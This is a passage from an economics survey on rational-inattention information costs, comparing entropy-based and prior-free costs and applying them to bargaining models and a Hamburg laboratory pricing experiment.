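Denti and colleagues also give a way to convert a prior-dependent cost into a prior-free one. The modeller picks a reference prior π\*, usually the uniform one, works out what each experiment would cost someone who held it, and charges everyone that price. For the entropy cost, the result is

cost = λ Σ π\*(θ) D(P_θ ‖ P\*)

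Here P_θ gives the chances of the signals in state θ, and P\* is their average across states under the reference prior. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly a signal from one distribution distinguishes it, on average, from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) ln[P(s)/Q(s)]

With an even reference prior, the 80% test costs 0.193λ for everyone. Each person still uses their own prior to apply Bayes' rule and calculate expected payoffs.

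The logit rule survives in a modified form. If option i pays u_i(θ) in state θ, the person chooses it with probability

P_i(θ) = w_i e^(r(θ)u_i(θ)/λ) / Σ_j w_j e^(r(θ)u_j(θ)/λ), where r(θ) = π(θ)/π\*(θ)

The weight w_i is the average chance of taking option i under the reference prior, whereas Matějka and McKay average under the person's own prior. The proof is short because the problem is the same as one in which the person holds the reference prior and the payoffs in each state are multiplied by r(θ). Giving a state twice its reference probability therefore has the same effect as doubling the payoffs in that state.

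To compare the two versions, suppose a person earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two states is true, and λ is 0.5. The table shows the probability of the first state given each guess.

| Prior for first state | Entropy cost: guesses first | Entropy cost: guesses second | Fixed-reference cost: guesses first | Fixed-reference cost: guesses second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
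| 0.6 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.867 | 0.107 |
| 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.852 | 0.095 |
| 0.8 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.836 | 0.086 |
| 0.85 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.850 | – |

Under the fixed-reference cost, the person concentrates on being right in the more likely state. At a prior of 0.7, they are right 97% of the time in the first state and 61% in the second, compared with 96% and 70% under the entropy cost. They also stop learning at a lower prior, about 0.83. Under the entropy cost, learning remains worthwhile up to 0.88 because the cost of a test falls as the prior rises.

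So the conversion breaks local invariance, as it must to fit the laboratory data, but it shifts accuracy in the wrong direction. Dean and Neligh's subjects became less accurate at lopsided priors when they chose the less likely answer. In this example, their accuracy when choosing that answer would instead rise from 88.1% at the even prior to 90.5% at a prior of 0.7.

If the prior never changes, choices can't be used to tell the two families apart, because a modeller can always take the actual prior as the reference prior, and the two costs then agree on every experiment. Richer data on preferences at that prior, such as how a person ranks menus of options before learning, don't help either. De Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, derive posterior-separable costs from two conditions on these rankings. Under the first, options that add nothing to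 either of two menus still add nothing when the menus are merged. Under the second, every menu has an equivalent single option, which the person would accept in place of the menu without learning anything. At a given prior, the entropy cost and the prior-free cost of Pomatto and colleagues both satisfy these conditions.

The choice of reference prior is harder to defend. Denti and colleagues call the uniform prior a convenient normalisation. Any prior that gives every state some probability would also give each test the same cost for everyone, but that cost would depend on the prior chosen. With 0.9 as the reference, the 80% test would cost everyone 0.073λ. The uniform prior also depends on how the modeller divides up the states, so splitting "faulty" into two kinds of fault can change the cost of a test that treats both kinds alike.

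### A constant price for evidence

Pomatto and colleagues avoid the need for a reference prior by starting from conditions on the prices themselves. They require that:

- experiments with the same information content have the same cost;
- two independent experiments cost the sum of their separate costs;
- an experiment that works with probability α, and otherwise yields nothing, costs α times as much as one that always works;
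- small changes in an experiment change its cost only slightly, in a technical sense.

The middle two conditions express constant marginal cost. If a company telephones customers to learn about demand, calling 100 would cost ten times as much as calling 10. Pomatto and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic when fixed costs are large.

They prove that a cost meets all four conditions exactly when it has the form

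cost = Σ β_ij D(P_i ‖ P_j)

where the sum runs over ordered pairs of states and the coefficients β_ij are not negative. They call this the log-likelihood ratio cost. D(P_i ‖ P_j) is the average strength of the evidence for state i over state j when i is true, and β_ij is the price of one more unit of that evidence. A doctor might face a high β for telling two viral infections apart and a low one for telling a viral infection from a bacterial one.

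For the 80% test, both divergences equal 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, or about 0.832, so the test costs 0.832 times the sum of the two coefficients. A second independent draw costs the same. Under the entropy cost, the first draw costs 0.193λ at an even prior and the second only 0.126λ, because by then the person is 80% sure of one state. Infinitely many draws cost 0.693λ in total, about 3.6 times the cost of the first. Pomatto and colleagues reasonably find this implausible for anyone who has to produce the draws.

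The coefficients can also make some states harder to distinguish than others. When states are numbers, Pomatto and colleagues suggest making β_ij proportional to 1/(i − j)². In their example, a researcher thinks that national income per head is between $20,000 and $80,000. Finding out whether it is an even number of dollars then costs about 6,700 times as much as finding out, with the same accuracy, whether it is above $50,000. With a uniform prior, the entropy cost is practically the same for both. The same coefficients imply that people are more accurate when the number of red balls is further from the midpoint, as Dean and Neligh observed.

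The coefficients need not be symmetric either. Consider two searches that test the claim that all swans are white. The first has a one-in-a-thousand chance of refuting the claim by finding a black swan, if there is one. The second has the same chance of proving the claim, if it is true. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false finding, and only β for "all white" against "not all white" is positive, the second search costs about six times as much as the first. Under the entropy cost with an even prior, they would cost the same.

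The log-likelihood ratio cost does little to explain the slow response to rewards. For a person with an even prior, it implies that raising accuracy from 67% to 75% takes a reward about 1.65 times as large, compared with 1.55 times under the entropy cost. Dean and Neligh had to make the reward 19 times as large. When all its coefficients are positive, the log-likelihood ratio cost is also infinite for any test that can rule out a state, so the model cannot include the free glance under the bonnet.

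Nothing in the formula refers to a prior. Yet for someone with a given prior q, the same cost equals the expected increase in

F(p) = Σ β_ij (p_i/q_i) ln(p_i/p_j)

from the prior to the posterior p. At a prior of 0.9 with both coefficients equal to 1, for example, F is 0 at the prior, 2.906 after a favourable result and −1.871 after an unfavourable one. These results occur 74% and 26% of the time, so the average increase is 1.664, or twice 0.832, exactly as at the even prior. The cost is therefore posterior-separable for each given prior, and the graphical method for finding the best posteriors still works. But the function F contains q, so a new prior means a new curve, and the best posteriors generally move.

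### Learning in small steps

Defenders of prior-dependent costs argue that assigning each experiment a fixed cost ignores how people learn. Someone who can stop at any time will look for the lowest-cost sequence of small experiments, and the cost of that sequence depends on their prior beliefs.

Morris and Strack (2019), in *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information Costs*, worked this out for two states. A person watches a noisy signal that drifts upwards in one state and downwards in the other. They pay c per unit of time and stop whenever they like. If p is the current belief in the first state and σ measures the noise, p changes with variance 4p²(1 − p)²/σ² per unit of time. The average value of a convex function φ(p) then rises at half that variance times its second derivative. If this rate always equals c, the expected total cost is the expected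 φ(posterior) minus φ(prior), whatever the stopping rule. The condition is

φ''(p) = cσ² / [2p²(1 − p)²]

When c is constant, the solution is φ(p) = (cσ²/2)(2p − 1) ln[p/(1 − p)]. This cost is posterior-separable in the strict form, but it has no upper bound, because reaching certainty would take an infinitely long sample. The impossibility result therefore does not apply to it.

The total is also proportional to a weighted average of the two divergences, with the prior probabilities as weights. For the symmetric 80% test, the divergences are equal, so the prior makes no difference. For a test that flags half of faulty cars and a tenth of sound ones, the divergence is 0.511 if the car is faulty and 0.368 if it is sound. As the prior changes, the cost varies between the same multiple of each number, so it stays well above zero.

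Solving the same equation in reverse gives the running cost that would produce the entropy cost, which is 2λp(1 − p)/σ². An hour of observation therefore costs about 25 times as much at a belief of 0.5 as at 0.99. Morris and Strack think a cost that falls as beliefs approach certainty may suit mental processing in some situations, but find it less natural when someone has to gather information physically.

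Hébert and Woodford let the person choose what to observe at each moment, and also obtained posterior-separable costs. Bloedel and Zhong (2020) generalise the argument in *The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information*. They start with any direct cost of experiments and derive an indirect cost, the lowest expected cost of reaching the same posteriors through a sequence of experiments. A cost can be indirect only if splitting the experiments into further steps would not lower it. They prove that no prior-free cost meets this condition.

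The log-likelihood ratio cost shows why. If both coefficients equal β, the car test above costs (0.511 + 0.368)β, or 0.879β, when the buyer runs it in one step. The buyer can instead build it from a long series of tiny symmetric tests, each of which costs 2β per unit of evidence. If the car is faulty with probability 0.1, the expected total cost of the series is 2β(0.1 × 0.511 + 0.9 × 0.368), or about 0.765β, so a buyer who is free to learn gradually would never run the test in one step.

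Under the entropy cost, buying the signals one at a time saves nothing. The first draw of the 80% signal costs 0.193λ and the second costs 0.126λ, which add up to the 0.319λ that the pair costs when bought together. The later version of the paper, Bloedel and Zhong (2025), accordingly presents sequential learning as a foundation for the strict form of posterior-separable costs.

Denti and colleagues reply that this foundation assumes what it should explain. A sequence of steps produces the entropy cost only if each step costs less as the learner grows more certain. That leaves unexplained why the cost of a step depends on the current belief. If it depends only on the experiment performed, the total may still vary with the prior, but it can't vanish near certainty. A step cost that depends only on the experiment seems right for fees and fieldwork. For mental effort, the cost of a step might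 fall as certainty grows, but this needs separate evidence.

When the cost of each small step of learning does not depend on the prior, the total cost can still be posterior-separable in some cases. *The Indirect Cost of Information* gives conditions for this when there are two states. Sampling at a constant cost per unit of time is one example. For three or more states, Denti and colleagues report Bloedel and Zhong's result that, if the cost of small steps satisfies a smoothness condition, the only total cost of the strict posterior-separable form that prior-free steps can produce is zero.

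Li and Liu (2026), in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, study a more concrete technology, in which a buyer can only buy repeated draws from a single source. They compare two sources of labels for a yes-or-no question. Each label from a crowd is right 75% of the time. In the expert pool, nine labels in ten are blank and the rest are right 99.9% of the time. With exactly twenty labels, the crowd gives the wrong answer 0.9% of the time and the experts 6.1%, mainly because all twenty expert labels may be blank. If the buyer can stop at any time and buys twenty labels on average, the error rates fall to 0.0017% for the crowd and 0.0005% for the experts.

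The ranking reverses because a buyer who can keep buying labels cares about the average evidence per label, which is 0.549 for the crowd and 0.689 for the experts. These figures imply that producing many independent copies of the 80% test takes about 1.5 crowd labels or 1.2 expert labels per copy. Because the test is symmetric, the number of labels needed is the same for every prior.

### Wider classes of cost

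With three or more states, Li and Liu find that producing two different tests together can cost less than producing them separately, because evidence collected for one may also serve the other. This violates the additivity condition of Pomatto and colleagues. Bordoli and Iijima (2025), in *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence*, replace that condition with sub-additivity, under which two independent experiments cost no more together than separately. They also use a weaker condition, about mixtures, in place of the one on experiments that sometimes fail. The resulting costs are built from a broader family of divergences and include Li and Liu's sampling costs.

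*Modeling information acquisition* proposes a class that includes members of both families. The modeller chooses a convex function f, and the cost of an experiment is

min over α of Σ α(s) f(P_1(s)/α(s), ..., P_n(s)/α(s))

Here α is a single distribution of signals, chosen to be as close as possible to the distributions in all n states. The cost measures how far those distributions are from α. One choice of f gives the entropy cost when it weights the states by the learner's prior, and the fixed-reference version when the weights are fixed. Other choices of f allow accuracy to respond much more slowly to rewards. The best plan again has a logit-like form, in which the prior multiplies the payoffs state by state and another function can replace the exponential.

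Posterior-separable costs guarantee that a more informative experiment never costs less. A modeller who defines a cost directly on experiments has to check that this holds. In *Blackwell-Monotone Information Costs*, Cheng and Kim (2024) give conditions under which a cost respects Blackwell's order in this way, and use them to extend earlier results on bargaining and persuasion to a wider range of costs.

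## A take-it-or-leave-it offer that is costly to read

A car dealer offers finance terms that run to twenty pages, and the buyer has to work out the total payments before signing or walking away. *Ultimatum Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2020) models this kind of bargain. The seller makes one offer. The buyer chooses what to learn about it, at an entropy cost, and then accepts or refuses. If the buyer refuses, both earn nothing.

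In the simplest case, the buyer knows that the car is worth 1 to them, and the seller has no costs. If reading the terms took no effort, the seller would ask for 1 and the buyer would accept, so the seller would take the whole gain from trade. When reading takes effort, the price is the state that the buyer does not know.

### Why almost any price can be an equilibrium

Suppose both sides expect a price of 0.6. As with the seller who always ships good items, the buyer's certainty makes the entropy cost of every experiment zero, even for a test that shows without error whether the price is exactly 0.6. The buyer runs this test and buys only if the price is 0.6. A seller who asks for anything else sells nothing, so the seller asks for 0.6, as the buyer expected. The same argument works for any price up to 1, so any division of the gain can be an equilibrium.

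In ordinary bargaining, the buyer's threat to refuse 0.7 would be empty, because a buyer who saw that price would gain 0.3 by accepting it. Economists exclude empty threats by requiring each player's plan to be in their interest after every move they can see. That requirement doesn't exclude the threat here, because the buyer never sees the price. The buyer was certain it would be 0.6 and learns only that it isn't, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what they should believe next. If they conclude that the price must be above 1, refusing makes sense.

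*Bargaining with Rational Inattention* (Ravid, 2018) describes how earlier models avoided the problem. In one, the seller publicly commits to a distribution of prices before the buyer decides what to learn. In another, the modeller limits the buyer to certain ways of learning.

Ravid also suggests that the cost depends on the prior because people find a routine transaction easier to follow than an unusual one. This is plausible for a buyer who receives the contract they expected. But the free threat requires the buyer to recognise an unexpected contract at no cost, and familiarity with the usual contract doesn't explain how they could do that.

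### Allowing for small mistakes

Ravid removes the free threats by supposing that the seller might occasionally ask for the wrong price. Say the buyer expects 0.6 but thinks there is a 1% chance that the price is 1.5, and λ is 0.5. Checking the price avoids a loss of 0.5 one time in a hundred, so it saves 0.005 on average. The entropy cost of the check is 0.028, more than five times as much. If the chance of a mistake is 0.01%, the check costs about ten times what it saves. So a buyer who thinks mistakes have any small positive probability will not check this carefully, although the check is free when that probability is exactly zero.

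Ravid calls an equilibrium credible if, for every price the seller could ask, the buyer's acceptance rule is also optimal under some beliefs that give that price a positive probability and are arbitrarily close to the equilibrium beliefs. The idea comes from Reinhard Selten's 1975 work on players who sometimes choose an action by mistake (a "trembling hand").

In a credible equilibrium, the Matějka–McKay rule applies to every price, including prices the seller never asks. If A(t) is the probability of accepting price t and p is the overall probability of accepting, then

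A(t) = p e^((v − t)/λ) / [p e^((v − t)/λ) + 1 − p]

If the buyer always accepts 0.6, then p = 1 and the formula gives A(t) = 1 at every price. The seller would then ask for much more, so a certain sale at 0.6 is not a credible equilibrium.

To find the price that does work, consider a seller who raises the price slightly. Per unit of the increase, the seller gains A(t) from buyers who still accept and loses t × A(t) × (1 − A(t))/λ from those who now refuse. The two are equal when

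t × (1 − A(t)) = λ

Only one price satisfies this condition, so the seller always asks for that price, and A(t) at that price equals p. If p is between 0 and 1, the acceptance rule gives A(t) = p only when t = v. Putting t = v into the seller's condition gives p = 1 − λ/v.

With v = 1 and λ = 0.5, the seller asks for 1 and the buyer accepts half the time, so the seller earns 0.5 on average. At a price of 0.8, the buyer would accept 60% of the time and the seller would earn 0.479. At 1.2, the buyer would accept 40% of the time and the seller would earn 0.482. If λ falls to 0.1, the buyer accepts 90% of the time. If λ is 1 or more, there is no trade.

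The buyer earns nothing in this equilibrium, whether they accept or refuse. They must sometimes refuse, because a buyer who always accepted would have no reason to read the terms, and the seller would overcharge. The lost trades cost λ on average. The buyer spends nothing on attention because the price is certain, but a different price would still change how often they accept. Ravid regards this equilibrium as the limit of cases in which the buyer is very slightly unsure of the price.

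Trade is also slow if the seller can make a new offer after each refusal. In the 2018 model, the seller asks for v every time. As the time between offers shrinks toward zero, the average wait approaches λ/[r(v − λ)], where r is both sides' discount rate. If r is 5% a year and λ is 1% of the car's value, the wait is about ten weeks.

### When quality is uncertain too

Now suppose that only the seller knows the car's quality, so the buyer has to learn about both the quality and the price. Take two equally likely qualities, worth 2 and 4, with λ = 1. Solving the acceptance rule and the seller's condition together gives this credible equilibrium:

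| Quality | Price | Chance buyer accepts | Chance if buyer knew the quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 57% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.64 | 73% | 75% |

The buyer overpays for the poor car and gets the good one for less than it is worth, but they accept the good car more often, so trade earns them 0.038 on average. Learning costs 0.013, which leaves a net gain of about 0.025.

The buyer's gain is small, but Ravid proves that it is always positive when quality is uncertain and trade occurs. The buyer could refuse every offer and earn zero without learning anything, so they acquire information only because it lets them do better. When quality is known, the price is certain in equilibrium and there is nothing to learn, so this argument does not imply that the buyer gains.

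Repeated offers can make the buyer's gain much larger. In the 2018 model, when offers are very frequent and λ approaches zero, it approaches half the difference between average and lowest quality. Here that limit is 0.5, twenty times the gain from a single offer with λ = 1.

Cusumano, Fabbri and Pieroth (2023), in *Competing to Commit*, restate Ravid's condition that trade is possible only if λ is below the value at which the average of e^(v/λ − 1) over qualities v equals 1. This limit is about 3.16 for qualities of 2 and 4, and v for a known quality. Below the limit there is exactly one credible outcome with trade, and the buyer still sometimes refuses. Ravid shows that his main results also hold when another continuous, strictly convex function replaces entropy in a posterior-separable cost.

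### The same bargain when reading has a fixed price

Denti and colleagues analyze the same game with a prior-free cost. They assume only that an uninformative experiment is free and that every informative one is costly, whatever the buyer believes. Checking the price is therefore costly even for a buyer who is certain that it is 0.6. Since they expect to learn nothing new, they don't check, and this eliminates the threat without considering the seller's mistakes.

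They return to the case where the buyer knows the good is worth v, and assume the highest price the seller can ask is above v. They then use three short arguments by contradiction to describe every equilibrium.

Trade sometimes fails. If the buyer always bought, they would have no reason to read the offer, so the seller would ask for the highest possible price. The buyer would lose by paying that price and would refuse, which contradicts the assumption that they always buy.

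**If there is any trade, the buyer gains from it.** Suppose the buyer sometimes bought but gained nothing on average, before counting the cost of information. They could earn the same by refusing without reading, and would avoid any cost of reading, so they would not read. Their chance of buying would then be the same at every price. The seller would again ask for the highest price and the buyer would refuse, which contradicts the assumption that they sometimes bought.

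**If there is any trade, the seller sometimes asks for less than v and sometimes for more.** Some prices must be below v because the buyer gains on average. If none were above v, the buyer could always buy without reading and do at least as well as by reading, but the seller would then charge more than v.

In Ravid's credible equilibrium with a known value v, the price is always v and the buyer gains nothing. Here the price has to vary, because the buyer would have no reason to read an offer whose price was certain. Denti and colleagues point out that the first two results hold unchanged when quality is uncertain, so unlike Ravid's results, they don't depend on whether quality is known. The results also hold if the buyer reads in stages.

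These arguments are simpler than Ravid's and don't need a formula for the cost, but they depend on the assumption that even the slightest information costs something at every prior. This is easy to accept when the buyer pays a lawyer to read the contract, but less obvious when the buyer glances at the first page and happens to see the price.

### A bargain with three possible prices

To calculate an equilibrium, Denti and colleagues use the fixed-reference version of the entropy cost. They set the good's value v to 1 and let the seller choose a price of 2/3, 1 or 2. The reference prior gives each price a probability of 1/3, and λ is 0.5.

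Let z be the chance that the buyer would buy if the three prices were equally likely. At a price of 1, the buyer earns nothing either way, and the logit rule gives an acceptance probability of z. The seller uses all three prices, so each must earn the same average amount, z. The buyer must therefore accept price t with probability z/t. With z = 0.5, the acceptance probabilities are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

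The seller's mix of prices has to make those probabilities optimal for the buyer. If the seller asks for t with probability σ(t), the logit rule gives

A(t)/(1 − A(t)) = [z/(1 − z)] × e^(3σ(t)(1 − t)/λ)

The 3 appears because the rule divides each probability by its reference value of 1/3. At the low price, the left side is 3 and the right side is e^(2σ), so the seller must use that price with probability (ln 3)/2, or about 0.55. At the high price, the left side is 1/3 and the right side is e^(−6σ), so the probability of that price is (ln 3)/6, or about 0.18. The seller asks for 1 the remaining 27% of the time.

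The buyer buys 59% of the time and gains 0.092 on average from trade. Information costs 0.044, so the buyer keeps about 0.048. The seller earns 0.5.

But other values of z also give equilibria. With λ = 0.5, any z above zero and up to about 0.58 works, as the same calculation shows:

| z | Chance of prices 2/3, 1 and 2 | Chance of trade | Seller's earnings | Buyer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
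| 0.10 | 0.23, 0.64, 0.12 | 11% | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
| 0.30 | 0.32, 0.53, 0.15 | 33% | 0.30 | 0.008 |
| 0.50 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 59% | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 0.58 | 0.79, 0.01, 0.20 | 75% | 0.58 | 0.108 |

There are also equilibria without trade, in which the seller asks for 1 or 2 and the buyer refuses without reading. Both sides do better in the lower rows of the table, but the model gives no reason to expect them to end up there. The prior-free cost rules out trade with certainty at a price of 0.6, but the chance of trade can still be almost anything from zero to 75%. Ravid's refinement gives a single chance of trade at each λ, while a precise prediction from the prior-free model still requires some way to choose among its equilibria.

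### Later models of hidden offers

The two sides can fail to agree even when the buyer doesn't choose what to learn. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2023) studies a player whose only information about an offer is a free, noisy signal. For example, one side might build an installation on disputed territory while the other cannot tell whether it has a military purpose. The side making the offer can demand more than the whole surplus. In every equilibrium with some agreement, it demands exactly the whole surplus, and the other side sometimes refuses.

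Suppose the surplus is 1 and the noise is normally distributed. In the equilibrium with the most agreement, the two sides agree 70% of the time when the variance of the noise is 0.5 and 38% of the time when it is 1. Letting the claimant describe the offer doesn't help, because a claimant who demanded too much would also call the demand modest.

Ravid's credible equilibrium with a known value is closely related. The buyer behaves as if they saw the price plus noise from a logistic distribution and accepted whenever the result was low enough. The responder earns nothing in either model. In Denti and colleagues' model, by contrast, any information is costly, so the buyer must gain from trade to be willing to read.

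Cusumano and colleagues add a second seller with an identical good, keep the entropy cost, and use a refinement much like Ravid's. At v = 1 and λ = 0.4, a single seller asks for 1, sells 60% of the time and earns 0.6. With two sellers, there is an equilibrium in which each asks for 2λ, or 0.8, and the buyer always buys from one of them. Together the sellers earn 0.8, more than the single seller, and the buyer keeps 0.2. The buyer's acceptance depends only on the difference between the two prices, but this is enough to stop either seller from overcharging. At λ = 0.2, each seller asks for only 0.4, and together they earn 0.4, compared with 0.8 for a single seller.

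This outcome depends on the entropy cost. Both prices are certain and equal, so the entropy cost of comparing them is zero. If every comparison had a positive fixed cost, the buyer would pick a seller without comparing prices, and each seller would gain by raising its price.

Fabbri (2025), in *Attention Holdup*, finds that Ravid's refinement can leave some attention free when the hidden choice is quality instead of price. A producer chooses quality and pays for it before trying to sell at a fixed price. A credible equilibrium with a single certain quality exists, but only because the entropy cost is zero when the buyer is certain. Fabbri adds a condition that excludes free attention. In any remaining equilibrium with positive quality, the producer randomises between zero quality and a quality worth more than the price, much as Denti and colleagues' seller asks for prices above and below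 v.

Trade can then disappear as attention becomes easier. As λ approaches zero, the buyer detects small differences in quality, and the high quality rises towards the maximum that the producer can make. That quality is expensive to produce, so the producer is strongly tempted to save money by supplying something worse. The buyer can remove the temptation only by buying less often, and in the limit there is no trade.

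## A laboratory market in which buyers must work out quality

In Ravid's game the buyer needs effort to learn the price, whereas in most shops the price is on the label and the quality takes effort to judge. *Strategic pricing with rational inattention to quality* (Martin, 2017) models such a market. A seller knows whether a product is good or poor and asks for a high or a low price. The buyer sees the price without effort, but learning the quality takes attention. In equilibrium, sellers of good products ask for the high price, and sellers of poor ones sometimes do the same.

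Daniel Martin and David Almog ran a version of this market with 238 subjects at the University of Hamburg and published the results in 2024. They changed only what the seller earned after a rejection. These earnings don't directly affect the buyer, so changing them should affect the buyer's attention only by changing what the buyer expects the seller to do.

### Why imitation has to be risky

In the Hamburg version, a product is worth 100 or 50 points to the buyer, with equal probability, and the price is 50 or 25. If the buyer accepts, the seller earns the price and the buyer earns the value minus the price. If the buyer rejects, the buyer gets 12.5 points and the seller gets τ, which is either 0 or 20.

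A buyer who sees the low price should accept without checking quality, since even a poor product gives a gain of 25. At the high price, a good product gives a gain of 50 and a poor one gives nothing, so the buyer wants only good ones.

The imitation rate η is the probability that the seller of a poor product asks for the high price of 50. Sellers of good products always ask for 50, so a buyer who sees that price has a prior of 1/(1 + η) that the product is good. If half of the sellers of poor products ask for 50, the prior is two-thirds.

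The seller of a poor product can ask for 25 and be sure of a sale. Asking for 50 earns 50 with probability d, the chance that the buyer accepts a poor product at the high price, and τ otherwise. A seller who sometimes does one and sometimes the other must earn the same from both, which requires

d = (25 − τ)/(50 − τ)

So buyers must accept half of the overpriced poor products when τ is 0, but only one in six when τ is 20. A failed imitation costs the seller less when the rejection payoff is higher, so buyers have to reject more imitations to keep sellers from all trying it.

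For the buyer, the Matějka–McKay choice rule links the two kinds of mistake. If g is the chance of accepting a good product at the high price, then

g/(1 − g) = [d/(1 − d)] × e^(Δ/λ)

where Δ is the difference between the buyer's payoffs from accepting a good product and a poor one. Neither the prior nor τ appears in the multiplier, so a buyer who accepts fewer poor products must also accept fewer good ones. The buyer becomes more cautious because there is more imitation. The two posteriors at which the buyer accepts and rejects stay where they were, and the buyer reaches the lower one more often.

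The entropy cost therefore predicts that when τ rises, sellers imitate more, buyers wrongly accept fewer poor products, and buyers wrongly reject more good ones. The table gives an example with λ = 40 and an assumed loss of 50 points when a buyer overpays for a poor product. Almog and Martin added this assumption to account for how often their buyers refused.

| At the high price | τ = 0 | τ = 20 |
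|---|---|---|
| Imitation rate | 30% | 69% |
| Poor products accepted | 50% | 17% |
| Good products rejected | 8% | 29% |
| Share good among accepted offers | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Share good among rejected offers | 0.337 | 0.337 |

Martin finds that easier attention usually discourages imitation, which makes prices a better guide to quality, but that it can also encourage imitation. Both happen in this example when τ is 20. If λ falls from 200 to 100, imitation rises from 69% to 76%. Buyers who can tell products apart slightly better are more willing to consider a high-priced one, so d stays at one in six only if a larger share of high-priced products are poor. If λ falls to 20, imitation drops to 23%. Buyers are then so good at spotting poor products that they would accept one in six of them only if most high-priced products were good.

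### The Hamburg experiment

Every subject played both roles. As sellers, they used a slider to choose the probability of asking for 50 when the product was poor. The computer priced all good products at 50, because sellers in an earlier version had done so 97% of the time. The subjects then spent 16 rounds as buyers, each time facing the strategy of a randomly chosen subject from the same session. To learn a product's value, they had to add up twenty numbers between −50 and 50 within two minutes. Points determined their chances of winning €20, with a separate prize for each role.

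The average imitation rate rose, as the model predicts, from 43.6% when τ was 0 to 55.2% when τ was 20. Buyers noticed the difference, estimating the average rate at 50.8% and 61.8% at the end. Halfway through, the gap between the two groups' estimates was smaller and not significant once Almog and Martin controlled for each subject's own choice as a seller. Buyers may therefore have adjusted partly by seeing how often high prices appeared, not only by thinking about the seller's incentives. For this reason, Almog and Martin based their main analysis of buyers on the last eight rounds.

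The next table shows what buyers did at the high price in those rounds. The figures imply that 72% of high-priced products were good when τ was 0 and 66% when it was 20. The last column shows what would have happened with the second mix of products if the posteriors had stayed the same.

| At the high price | Observed, τ = 0 | Observed, τ = 20 | τ = 20 with unchanged posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
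| Good products rejected | 23.4% | 17.8% | 33% |
| Poor products accepted | 18.2% | 13.7% | 12% |
| Share good among accepted offers | 0.914 | 0.921 | 0.914 |
| Share good among rejected offers | 0.421 | 0.286 | 0.421 |

Buyers made fewer wrong acceptances and fewer wrong rejections. The fall in wrong acceptances fits the entropy cost, but under that cost wrong rejections should have risen by nine or ten percentage points, and they fell by about six. Every posterior-separable cost in the strict form implies locally invariant posteriors, so the result counts against that whole class.

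Buyers facing the poorer mix of products must have learned more than the first group, rather than just judging the results of the same experiment more strictly. With the first group's experiment and decision rule, the poorer mix would have lowered the share of good products to 0.891 among accepted offers and 0.357 among rejected ones. A stricter rule could raise the first share, but only by rejecting offers more promising than those already rejected, which would raise the second share too. The observed shares were 0.921 and 0.286, so the first was higher than the same experiment and rule would have produced, and the second was lower.

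### How strong the evidence is

The buyers' choices make little sense if they cared only about points. When τ was 0, 42% of the high-priced products they rejected were good. Accepting all of them would have earned 21 points on average, compared with 12.5 for rejecting. Even when τ was 20, accepting would have earned 14.3.

Almog and Martin attribute this to a dislike of accepting unfair offers, which earlier bargaining experiments had found when the amount to be divided was uncertain. They estimate how large this dislike must be for the rejections to make sense. Their narrowest range, which assumes the dislike is the same for people who are good and bad at arithmetic, runs from about 21 to 290 points. They use 50 and admit that this choice within the range is arbitrary.

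No single value of λ would make the entropy cost fit both groups. Under that cost, the share of good products among accepted offers divided by the share among rejected ones equals e^(37.5/λ), where 37.5 is the gain from accepting a good product instead of rejecting it. This ratio doesn't depend on how much buyers dislike overpaying for poor products. The observed ratio was 2.17 when τ was 0 and 3.22 when it was 20, which would require λ to be about 48 in the first group and 32 in the second.

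That could happen if the second group found addition easier. Each subject saw only one value of τ, and the two groups differed in their maths test scores and in how many subjects had a friend in the session. After controlling for both, Almog and Martin still found that the second group's mistake rate at the high price was 4.7 percentage points lower than the first group's, which was 21.4%. The difference was significant at the 5% level when they treated every round as independent, but only at the 10% level when they allowed for correlation between the same person's choices.

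Tested separately, the fall in wrong rejections had a p-value of 0.033 and the fall in wrong acceptances had a p-value of 0.19, so the second could easily be chance. These tests also treated rounds as independent. The evidence that buyers became more accurate is therefore weaker than the evidence that the entropy prediction failed, since the prediction would be wrong even if the true rate of wrong rejections had stayed the same.

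### Passing the test for prior-free costs

If the cost of an experiment doesn't depend on the prior, there is a simple check on whether buyers chose well. Swapping the two groups' experiments should not raise their combined payoff, since the total cost would stay the same. Almog and Martin report that their buyers pass this check, which Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen had adapted from earlier work for their 2021 study.

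The reported averages suggest that the choices only just pass this test. With a dislike of 50 points, the second group's more accurate experiment is worth 2.34 points more than the less accurate one when τ is 20, and 2.30 points more when τ is 0. The choices are therefore consistent with a prior-free cost if the extra accuracy costs between 2.30 and 2.34 points. With a dislike of 30 points, also within the estimated range, the extra accuracy would be worth slightly more to the first group than to the second, and the same averages would fail the test.

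Even a clear pass would show only that some prior-free cost can explain the choices, without supporting a particular formula. One obvious candidate, the fixed-reference version of the entropy cost, gets the direction of the change in wrong rejections wrong. With a uniform reference prior, a dislike of 50 and λ of 20, it predicts a rise from 5% to 7%. The ordinary entropy cost makes the same mistake, predicting a rise from 6% to 8% at this λ. The Hamburg results are good evidence that the posteriors moved, but they give only weak support for any particular replacement for entropy.

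In de Clippel and Rozen's experiment, a sender who knows the state can make the state harder for the receiver to work out. Senders did this strategically, and the receivers' average choices after such messages passed the same check. This is some independent evidence that people adjust their attention sensibly to another player's motives. The receiver's prior changed in their experiment because the communication channel became noisier, whereas in Hamburg it changed because sellers responded to a new payoff.

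Receivers coped less well in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Complex Disclosure* (2018). Senders had to tell the truth but could choose how complicated to make their reports, and they chose complicated ones more than half the time. Complexity benefited senders because receivers made systematic mistakes. Receivers may have been naive about why a sender would complicate a report, or overconfident about their ability to work through it.

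### Predicting what someone else will learn

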